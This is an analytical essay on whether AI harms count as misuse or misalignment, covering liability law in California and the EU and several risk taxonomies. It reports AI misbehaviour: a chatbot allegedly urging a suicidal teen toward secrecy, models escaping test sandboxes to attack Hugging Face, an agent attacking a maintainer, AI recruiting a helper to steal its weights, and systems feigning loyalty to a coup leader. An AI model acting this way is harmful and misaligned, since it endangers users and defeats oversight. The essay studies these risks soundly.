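In product liability law, "misuse" means using a product in a way its maker did not intend, whether or not the user wants to hurt anyone. Someone who stands on a dining chair to change a light bulb is misusing the chair. Manufacturers have to plan for misuse they can foresee. For example, carmakers must design cars that protect people in a crash, even though cars are not meant to be crashed.

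Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. More ordinary misuse can still reduce what the manufacturer pays. By this standard Bob doesn't misuse his system, since he runs it to make his business thrive, which is what its makers sold it for. Anyone harmed by his purchase would have to argue that the system was dangerous when used as intended.

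### Comparative fault

California law used to deny damages to victims who were even slightly careless. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), the state's Supreme Court replaced that rule with comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault and reduces the victim's damages by the victim's own share. If the loss is $1 million and the jury assigns 50% to the developer of an AI system, 30% to the company that ran it and 20% to the victim, the victim recovers $800,000. The jury does not have to decide whether the harm was misuse, misalignment or an accident.

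Three years later the court extended comparative fault to strict product liability, which holds a manufacturer liable for harm from a defect however careful it was. Juries may now have to weigh a person's carelessness against a flaw in a product, and critics objected that the two have no common scale. The American Law Institute recommends considering how each party behaved, including what they knew or intended, and how strongly their conduct was connected to the harm. Each party's percentage of responsibility therefore reflects both fault and causation. A reckless person whose conduct contributed a little and a slightly careless person whose conduct contributed a lot could each be assigned 30%.

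### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress.

The parents argue that the product worked as designed and that the design was dangerous. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT validated whatever Adam expressed, discussed suicide methods with him and drew him away from the people close to him. When he wrote that he wanted someone to notice and try to stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep his thoughts from his family.

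The complaint attributes this conduct to decisions by OpenAI. ChatGPT at first refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model at issue, OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and never to change or quit the conversation. It also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, which the lawyers consider incompatible with the first instruction. In February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Edelson PC alleges that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing fits the parents' account, but a teenager whose condition was worsening for other reasons might also have turned to the chatbot more often.

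In November 2025, OpenAI answered by attributing the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Its terms forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11 and that he had asked people in his life for help without success. Particle.news' *OpenAI Denies Liability in Teen Suicide Lawsuit, Citing Misuse of ChatGPT* reports the company's claim that the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI also questioned whether any "cause" can be attributed to the death.

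| | The parents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model's conduct | It validated his suicidal thoughts and encouraged secrecy | It repeatedly urged him to seek help |
| Adam's conduct | He used the product as OpenAI had designed it | He broke the terms of use |
| The cause of his death | Deliberate design choices | His misuse, at least in part, after years of suicidal thoughts |

The chat logs OpenAI relies on are sealed, and the company says the complaint quotes them selectively, so outsiders can't yet judge which account is more representative. Both accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot could recommend a crisis line many times and still say things that made the crisis worse.

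OpenAI's five descriptions of Adam's use have different legal effects. "Unauthorised" refers to the terms of use, but a rule against asking about self-harm suggests that OpenAI expected some people to ask. "Unforeseeable" is the one that could provide a complete defence, but it looks like the weakest, because OpenAI had written instructions for these very conversations. The company could reply that it foresaw the subject but not a user who would continue after a hundred suggestions to get help. But each suggestion would also mark a point where its software had detected a danger and let the conversation continue. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

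In the parents' account, the company is the party most like Bob. They allege that executives knew the features that foster emotional attachment would endanger minors without safeguards, and launched them anyway to win the market. If a jury believed that, it could assign OpenAI a large share of the fault and still assign some to Adam, without having to choose between the labels "misuse" and "misalignment".

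No jury appears to have considered the case yet. *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026) reported in February that a San Francisco judge had grouped the case with 12 similar suits so that one court could manage them. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the group to grow to 50 or more, in litigation that could last years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By December 1, 2026, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

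A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI maintains, a service. If it is a service, strict product liability doesn't apply and the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. A federal judge in Florida was more receptive to a similar claim against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. She let most of a bereaved mother's claims proceed, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

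### Whether a vulnerable minor makes a knowing choice

Adam's state of mind could matter even if the jury finds ChatGPT defective, because any fault jurors assigned to him would reduce his parents' damages. California juries compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience, rather than with an adult. At 16, Adam was old enough for a jury to find him at fault under this standard.

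The rule about suicide is harder on families. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court said that when a defendant's negligence causes someone distress, that person's suicide breaks the causal chain if they could still understand and control the act, but not if they had an uncontrollable impulse. This makes it hard to hold a negligent defendant liable when someone plans a suicide over several months with badly impaired judgment throughout.

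OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant to causation, since it suggests that he might have died without ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that he chose freely. If he had been ill since he was 11, his judgment, like the injured worker's in *Corr*, was probably impaired before he used the chatbot. The suggestions that he seek help are better evidence that he knew of an alternative, but people in a suicidal crisis often can't act on such advice.

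Hart and Honoré's standard also requires the choice to be informed. Besides understanding death, a person needs a roughly accurate view of what they are giving up, including who would help them and whether they might recover. Edelson PC alleges that the chatbot told Adam that his brother knew only the version of Adam he let people see, while the chatbot had seen everything. If that is true, the chatbot was distorting the beliefs that an informed choice depends on. Adam's wish for someone to stop him also suggests that he had not settled on dying.

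On the parents' account, Adam's act falls well short of a free, deliberate and informed choice. On OpenAI's account, ChatGPT may have played a smaller part, but a distressed 16-year-old would still hardly be comparable to Bob. Even if a court regarded Adam's choice as free, under *Reeves* a company with a duty to guard against that choice could still be liable. OpenAI disputes that it owes such a duty in the shooting cases, and the families will have to establish one from how it designed and marketed the product.

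### California's ban on the autonomy defence

In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI attributes the harm to the user. A developer might instead argue that the AI system acted by itself. California barred that defence with AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not assert as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

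*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. AB 316 removed this kind of defence, though the committee knew of no defendant who had won with it.

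Technet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version of the bill because they feared it would exclude evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Before the final vote, legislators clarified that defendants may still present any other affirmative defence, evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

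A developer can therefore still argue that its system had nothing to do with the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the user or another company was more at fault. OpenAI makes this kind of argument in *Raine*, so AB 316 would do little to stop its defence. A court is unlikely to read the permission to blame another "entity" as covering the AI system itself, although Air Canada had called its chatbot an entity. That reading would defeat the purpose of the ban, and AI systems currently have no legal personality.

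The case of MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that wrote an article attacking a software maintainer, shows how the law might work. If the maintainer sued in California, the agent's operator could not argue in his defense that the agent wrote the article on its own initiative. He could argue that the model's developer should have made it less vindictive, and the developer could point to the agent's combative personality file. A jury could divide the fault between the operator and the developer, but it could not assign 60% to the agent, which would leave the maintainer unable to collect that share.

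AB 316 doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay. The maintainer would still have to prove each part of his claim, and he would lose a negligence case if the operator and the companies had all taken reasonable care. Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps would see one here, and the statute only stops defendants from using it as an excuse.

Foreseeability is likely to be the main dispute when an AI system does something nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November and called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes, and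 counts 80 known incidents. If he can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. The company said the suit singles it out over misalignment, a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but a danger is easier to foresee when the whole industry knows about it.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union settled the dispute over whether software is a product with its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which includes software in its definition of a product. One of the directive's recitals says to treat AI developers as manufacturers. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and older ones remain under the 1985 rules.

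A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The last factor makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid liability by arguing that its system changed after release. Matthias's argument about the robot dog started from that kind of change. A developer that still controls its software can't escape liability by showing that the defect came from a later update.

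Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may then rebut the presumption. This could help someone who has a transcript of what a chatbot told them but cannot find out why the chatbot said it.

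Under Article 13, when a defect and another person's act together cause damage, the manufacturer must still pay the victim in full. It can then try to recover some of the money from the other person under national law. Article 13 also lets a court reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The 1985 directive had much the same rules, but applying them to software is new.

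One conversation can fall under both rules. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two American suits over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, whom he killed before killing himself. The suits allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let the suit for Soelberg's estate continue alongside the one for his mother's estate, partly because the cause of her death and the cause of his may be separate questions. Under Article 13, Soelberg's conduct would be the act of a third party in his mother's case and possibly the fault of the injured person in his own.

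Suppose a defective chatbot gives a user bad advice, he acts on it carelessly, and somebody suffers a loss of 1,000,000, made up of 400,000 in medical bills and lost earnings and 600,000 in compensation for pain. A court finds the defect and the user's carelessness equally to blame. Under a ballot measure California passed in 1986, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the compensation for pain but may have to pay all of the medical bills and lost earnings.

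| Who suffers the loss | What the developer pays in California | What the developer pays under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A bystander | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The user | 500,000 | 500,000 if the court uses the same percentages, though it may choose another reduction |

The user and the chatbot behave the same way in each case, and the court's view of their fault does not change, but the developer pays anywhere from half the loss to all of it, depending on who is harmed and where. The amount a developer pays is therefore a poor guide to how far its product caused the harm, and an even poorer guide to whose values the outcome expressed. Legislators choose such rules partly to decide who should bear the risk that a careless user cannot pay.

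In a case like *Raine*, the directive would also prevent OpenAI from using its terms of service to limit its liability to the injured person, though OpenAI could still cite them as evidence about the product or the user's fault. Article 13 doesn't define "fault" or mention children, so national courts would have to decide whether a vulnerable 16-year-old's act counts as fault.

### Why a court could not divide liability in Bob's case

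The estate of Soelberg's mother could sue a named company over her death. The people who lose most from Bob's purchase won't be born for centuries, and by then he and the sellers will be dead. Claims under the directive normally expire after 10 years, long before the AI systems take control. The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to property or data that isn't solely for professional use. People living in a future where nobody gets to decide anything may suffer none of these harms.

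Bob would probably not be a defendant under the directive, because he neither made nor sold the system. His victims would need another legal claim against him, and he would answer that thousands of other owners had done the same.

Courts can sometimes act before there is a victim to compensate. In November 2026 a group of nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could destroy civilization. They also describe incidents in which models escaped from test environments. In its own suit, Florida has asked for a narrower order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models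 without outside oversight.

These suits are closer to Bob's case because they concern a disaster that has not happened yet. They still need defendants whom a judge can order to stop, and it is easier to order five companies to stop than every business owner who might want their products. A judge asked for such an order would have to decide whether the companies' conduct was unlawful, but not what percentage of the future harm Bob was responsible for.

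## Whether to keep, combine or replace the labels

A court can divide the cost of a harm without deciding whether it was misuse or misalignment, but people who plan safeguards or count incidents need some way to sort their cases. They have proposed four ways to handle cases that involve both a person and an AI system: apply several labels at once, file the case under "accident", use a single broader label, or record the separate facts of the case.

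Bob's case is an awkward test for these proposals because he wants only a thriving business. In two other cases, the person wants something plainly illegitimate.

### A recruited helper and a leader after a coup

In Shah and colleagues' example, a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. The example doesn't specify his motives, so suppose he works for the developer and hopes to sell a copy of the model. The AI system needs him to get its weights out of the company, and he needs its advice to get past the security checks. Both want the theft, for different reasons, and the AI system approached him first.

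Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, imagines a person who has seized power with the help of AI systems and believes he is in charge. But the AI systems will almost certainly end up in control, and they keep him in place for now because a human leader is convenient in international politics. Finnveden asks whether this counts as a takeover by a human or by AI.

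Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Finnveden co-wrote, explains how a leader could end up in this position. Dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and advanced AI could remove that need. A leader with loyal AI systems could keep the power he seized, but if the systems were only pretending to be loyal, his coup might succeed for a while before they seized power themselves. Forethought adds that people are less likely to attempt a coup with systems that are obviously misaligned. The leader must therefore be mistaken about his systems, whereas Bob understands his.

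Finnveden points out that the choice of label doesn't affect the practical conclusion. Suppose that ten out of a hundred possible futures contain a coup of this sort, and that in four of the ten the AI systems later discard the leader. An analyst who calls all ten human takeovers will report that 40% of human takeovers turn into AI takeovers. An analyst who calls those four AI takeovers from the start will report six human takeovers, none of which turns into an AI takeover. Both expect AI systems to end up ruling in four futures and people in six. But a reader who mixes the two counts might conclude from the second analyst's figures that a human coup prevents an AI takeover, and wrongly apply this to all ten coups.

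### Several labels at once

Shah and colleagues let their areas of risk overlap, so they can handle a mixed case mainly by applying the safeguards for each area involved. In the case of the recruited helper, the developer would guard the weights as it would against any thief and also limit what the AI system can access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise allows for risks that span its categories, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions cascades in which misuse enables misalignment.

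This approach lets people act before they settle who was mainly responsible for the harm. Two engineers can agree on every safeguard even if they disagree about whether that was the helper or the AI system. Companies could also adopt it easily, since some already organize their safety rules around the labels.

But using both labels doesn't show how the two problems are connected. The cases of the recruited helper and the leader after a coup both involve misuse and misalignment. In the first, a misaligned system sought out a misuser, while in the second, a misuser gave misaligned systems their opportunity. Anyone who wants to stop the sequence early needs to know which problem came first.

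The definitions cause another problem if the leader runs the company that built the AI systems. Forethought considers the heads of leading AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup. If the leader's intention counts as the company's, the coup doesn't go against the developer's intent, and only the misalignment label still applies, so an analyst would have to classify the coup as a failure to align the AI systems.

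### Filing mixed cases under accident

In the comments on Krueger's post about the word "accident", Rob Bensinger proposed choosing one label according to whether the developers intended the bad result. If someone tries to use AI to become a dictator but fails to align it, Bensinger would call the resulting disaster an accident, because what people wanted from an AI system doesn't matter if they are completely unable to get it. He expected such a disaster to unfold much like any other accident.

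Bensinger's rule is appealing because it directs attention to the technical problem, which would be the same whoever launched the system. If a saint launched the would-be dictator's misaligned system, the same disaster would follow. Another commenter observed that newcomers tend to worry about bad people using AI successfully, and overlook the possibility that bad people won't be able to control it at all.

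The argument's weakness is its assumption that a saint and a coup plotter would launch the same system. Finnveden argues that a person attempting a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotter has to trust the AI systems and can't easily use people to control them, since most people oppose the plan. A plotter may also want systems that hide their loyalties from everyone else, as Forethought warns, and a saint would have no reason to build those. Even a goal the plotter never achieves can therefore make an AI takeover more likely.

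Bensinger's rule also works best when the person fails immediately. Finnveden's leader might govern for years before the AI systems discard him, and the opponents he imprisons in that time suffer as he intended. It would be strange to call their imprisonment an accident because the AI systems later discarded him. An analyst could call his time in power misuse and the later takeover an accident, but that treats them as two outcomes with separate labels.

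Bob gets what he wanted, so the rule doesn't apply to him. Bensinger's more basic question doesn't settle the case either, because Grace doesn't say what the makers of the business systems intended.

### Misaligned coalitions

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024) suggested dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He observed that people were still using AI systems as tools. As the systems become agents, he argued, misusing one will mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. After that, it may behave just as a misaligned system would. The cyberattack that a developer reported in November 2025 came close to this, since people stepped in only at critical decisions.

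Ngo proposed replacing the two labels with "misaligned coalition", a term for a group of humans and AI systems that are trying to grab power illegitimately. His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. He thinks people working on safeguards usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge of a coalition. The term works well for the leader after a coup, because he and his AI systems are a misaligned coalition whatever the answer to Finnveden's question about who has really taken over.

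Ngo had no finished classification of coalitions, but he drew attention to their size. He thinks states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss these weapons as a danger from terrorists and conclude that developers shouldn't release powerful models openly. But a state will have capable AI systems whether or not anyone releases them, so open models might do more to help its potential victims defend themselves. He made the same point about misalignment, saying that a misaligned model on one server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that a major military has deployed widely.

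The size of the coalition matters in the other two cases too. The helper and his AI system are a small coalition, and the developer can make the theft harder by giving very few people access to the model. The leader's coalition is large, and the same restriction may give him his opportunity. Forethought therefore recommends sharing AI capabilities with several independent groups, such as auditors and different parts of government. A planner would not learn from the labels "misuse" or "misalignment" that the two cases call for conflicting limits on access.

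Who is in charge may still matter. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, tentatively argues that a person taking over the world would plausibly be worse than AI doing so. He expects future AI systems, on average, to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Many people would disagree, but they would also think it matters who ends up in control. A planner who can put in place only one of two safeguards needs to know which kind of takeover each would prevent.

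Ngo's definition also seems to leave out Bob. He isn't trying to grab power, and his AI systems gain it by running businesses, which may be legal. If we stretched "illegitimate" to cover any gain in power that humanity would reject if it understood what was happening, we would have to judge the outcome before applying the label. Grace's worry was that an ordinary economy could destroy the future through purchases like Bob's, and a label for power grabs won't cover most of those purchases.

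### Recording separate facts

Krueger advised people who want to distinguish accidents from misuse to say more clearly what they mean. Some researchers who catalogue AI risks and incidents do something similar by recording several facts about each entry.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* introduces a database of more than 1,700 risks, drawn from 74 existing frameworks. For each risk, the database records three facts about its cause:

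- **Entity:** whether the risk comes from a decision or action by an AI system, by humans, or from something else, including ambiguous cases.
- **Intent:** whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

Under the definition of intent, the ruined future counts as intentional because Bob expected it to result from pursuing his goal, even though he never aimed at it. The entry for entity has no option for "a person and an AI system together", so a jointly chosen outcome would probably fall under "other", alongside unclear cases. The database also has only one entry for intent per risk, but the leader and his AI systems had different intentions, since he expected the coup and they expected his removal.

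In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified six ways AI leads to harm. She drew on a review of more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, then tested the six on a random sample of 200 incidents.

| Intentional harm | Unintentional harm |
|---|---|
| Harm by design: a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | AI failure: the system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased |
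| AI misuse: someone uses a system for harm, against its developer's intentions | Failure of human oversight: a human and a machine working together fail to prevent harm |
| Attack on an AI system: a cyberattack causes the system to behave harmfully | Integration harm: deploying the system in a particular setting has harmful consequences that nobody intended |

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, since people often attack an AI system to misuse it. "Harm by design" also fills a gap in Shah and colleagues' definitions, which don't cover a developer who sets out to hurt people. Hoffmann's examples include apps for making fake nude images of real people, which she separates from misuse because the remedy depends on who intends the harm. A government can ban an app made for this purpose, but a general image generator has many harmless users and needs safeguards against misuse.

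Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum. Developers and operators who negligently fail to consider the consequences, or recklessly disregard them, fall between those who cause harm deliberately and those who cause harm that nobody could have foreseen. Outsiders usually can't see how these people made their decisions, so she treats unclear cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. Under that rule, Bob's purchase would count as unintentional unless he had written down his suspicions. It would count as intentional under the MIT AI Risk Initiative's definition, so two careful researchers could record the same decision in opposite ways.

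Hoffmann's default is reasonable for someone who has to classify hundreds of incidents from press reports, but it affects the totals. It would put MJ Rathbun's attack on a software maintainer under unintentional harm, although the maintainer thought there was a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved it. In a database of a hundred such cases, about twenty deliberate attacks would be recorded as unintentional. Hoffmann suggests that later work could record intent in more detail.

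*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no entries with quantities. It has separate variables for how misaligned an autonomous AI system is and how severe the human misuse is, and others for the system's capability, autonomy, access to the outside world and persistence. Misalignment and misuse can then both be high, as they are for the recruited helper. Bob's case remains difficult to classify, because misuse in this scheme concerns harmful human purposes. His purpose is to run a good business, and the harm comes from what he is willing to accept to do so.

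### The three cases under each proposal

Some entries in the following table are extrapolations, since these schemes weren't designed for such cases. The database entries come from the two schemes that record separate facts.

| Proposal | Bob | The recruited helper | The leader after a coup | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply several labels | Misalignment if the makers didn't want the harm, and perhaps misuse or structural risk | Misuse and misalignment | Misuse and misalignment, or only misalignment if he is the developer | Which problem led to the other |
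| File under accident | No clear answer, since Bob gets what he wanted | Accident if the helper can't get what he wants | Accident, since he can't keep power | The person's intentions, and any harm done before the AI prevails |
| Misaligned coalition | Probably not a coalition | A small coalition | A large coalition | Who is in charge, and harm without a power grab |
| Entity, intent and timing | Entity unclear; intentional; after deployment | Entity unclear; intentional; before or after deployment | Entity unclear; intentional; after deployment | Which party intended what |
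| Six mechanisms of harm | Probably integration harm | AI misuse and AI failure | AI misuse or harm by design, with AI failure | The AI system's own goals |

In the last row, all three of Hoffmann's intentional mechanisms cover only people's intentions, so an AI system that deliberately deceives its user must be classed as an "AI failure", alongside systems that make ordinary errors. This gap may not have mattered much for the incidents she studied, many of which involved software built for a single purpose. It would matter more for incidents like the Mythos 5 test, where the model invented people to pressure a maintainer.

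Applying several labels loses the least information in the two power-seeking cases, and a planner could restore most of what is missing by noting which party acted first. None of the proposals classifies Bob's case well. They all have categories for malice and error, but Bob knowingly accepts a harm he doesn't want.

### Whether the same safeguards work

Ngo argues for a single label partly because he thinks people who try hard to prevent misuse will end up doing much of the engineering work that prevents misalignment. He gives several pairs of similar tasks. The first two columns below show three of these pairs, and the last column adds a way the two tasks still differ.

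| Against a misaligned AI system | Against misuse | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor what the AI system does | Monitor what users do with it | A developer can suspend a user and keep the model, but a misaligned model needs correcting or replacing |
| Detect a model that behaves well and then changes its mind | Detect a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model | Investigators may be able to trace the person who planted a backdoor |
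| Stop AI systems from passing each other hidden messages | Stop users from writing jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round a model's safety training | Both AI systems may want the hidden message to get through, while the developer has trained the model to resist a jailbreak |

Shah and colleagues' own plans confirm part of this, because they use monitoring and limits on access against both misuse and misalignment. They still hold that safeguards against bad human actors differ significantly from safeguards against bad AI actors. When they prepare for misuse, they test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, since a model that can't help with an attack needs no further protection against attackers. For misalignment, they start with better oversight in training.

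The two positions are closer than they look. Ngo is right that many of the same tools help prevent both misuse and harm from misaligned models. But a developer prevents misuse partly by relying on the model, which it trains to refuse harmful requests, whereas it relies partly on people to supervise and correct a misaligned model.

In a mixed case, both parties may be untrustworthy, so the AI system won't refuse the helper's requests and the helper won't report the AI system. A planner who just combines the two sets of safeguards may therefore get less protection than expected. Shah and colleagues allow that such a case may need its own safeguards.

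One such safeguard is to ensure that the AI system would need help from more than one person. Shah and colleagues want to limit how many people can access a model's weights alone. Suppose 20 employees can each copy the weights alone, and the AI system has a 5% chance of persuading each one to help. The chance that it finds at least one helper is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only five employees have access and any copy needs two of them, the chance falls to about 2%. These figures are invented, and they hold only if the employees decide independently and nobody reports being approached. In practice, each failed approach would risk exposing the AI system. Forethought recommends similar measures against coups, including requiring several people to approve sensitive AI research and security that holds even against senior executives.

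In a discussion of Forethought's report, Davidson gives another reason to expect an overlap. A misaligned AI system could divide and rule, gaining influence by offering greedy people more power. He compares this with what he believes the conquistadors did. If strong institutions prevent people from seizing power illegitimately, the AI system has less to offer them. He also expects specific measures to reduce both dangers, such as auditing models for hidden goals, protecting them from tampering, and setting clear rules for AI in government and the military.

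This argument is strongest for the leader, whose ambition the AI systems exploit. It is weaker for the recruited helper, who wants money and doesn't need political power to get it. It hardly applies to Bob. His bargain has the same structure, since his AI system also gains influence by giving him what he wants, but he wants a successful business, and rules against coups won't stop him from accepting that.

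Davidson himself suggests an exception to the overlap. He guesses that merging advanced AI development into a single project would make a human takeover more likely but reduce the risk from misalignment. Someone deciding whether to support such a project would have to compare the two risks, and a label that combines them makes that difficult.

### The trade-off between alignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a trade-off between alignment and misuse that comes from the techniques used for alignment. Learning-from-feedback techniques train a model on ratings of its answers from people or another model. Representation engineering directly changes the model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power. Both give people finer control over what the model does.

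That control can increase misuse in two ways. First, a more helpful and honest model is also more useful to users who want accurate instructions for doing something terrible. Developers train models to be harmless as well, but users have found many ways round this training, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Second, developers can use the same techniques to give a model bad goals, or a government can force them to. The researchers who introduced one form of learning from feedback acknowledged that their method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

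Who can exploit a technique depends on the access it requires. Anyone who can talk to a model can try a jailbreak. Retraining a model through feedback requires permission to adjust it, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity. Usually only the developer has that access, unless the weights are public. Features meant to protect people can also create risk. Many safety researchers want AI systems to accept outside correction, but a system that accepts any correction will also accept one from a criminal who has gained control of it.

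Shah and colleagues mention the same flexibility as an advantage. They write that if developers can align models to arbitrary targets, governments will be able to regulate models by setting even rather vague requirements. That is true, but this flexibility would also make the technique valuable to a dictator.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that their argument is speculative and covers only a few techniques. A critic could reply that any useful tool is easier to misuse than a useless one, and that companies would have made their models useful even if nobody had cared about alignment. This reply is a fair defence of alignment researchers, but it doesn't help a planner decide what to protect against next.

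A merged label could hide a change in the source of the danger. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 8% from misalignment and 2% from misuse, and counts no catastrophe twice. A new technique then makes its AI systems much more obedient, which lowers the risk from misalignment to 3% but raises the risk from misuse to 7%. If the developer tracks only the total risk from misaligned coalitions, which stays at 10%, it may conclude that the technique did nothing. Separate figures would show that the technique reduced the risk from misalignment and that misuse is now the main danger. Tracking the size of coalitions, as Ngo recommends, would reveal some of this change, but only if misusers tended to form larger or smaller coalitions than misaligned AI systems did.

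The trade-off isn't inevitable. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile input, which makes jailbreaks harder without directly making the model easier to steer. Developers could also try to align AI systems with the interests of everyone the systems might affect. In principle, there would then be no group whose interests were left out for a user to exploit, though someone might still retrain a system to serve themselves.

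Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about social measures, many of which seem to reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment. They suggest easing the race between developers, requiring independent risk assessments before release, and clarifying who is liable for harm. A government can adopt these measures without deciding which risk is greater, and using Ngo's single label would cause few problems here.

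Whether to publish the weights of powerful models is a harder question. Publishing them gives more people a chance to misuse the models and makes it harder to ensure they deploy them in an aligned way. But it also helps independent researchers study safety, and it makes it harder for a few people to keep powerful AI to themselves. A planner who mainly fears the recruited helper would probably keep the weights secret, while one who mainly fears the leader after a coup has a reason to publish them.
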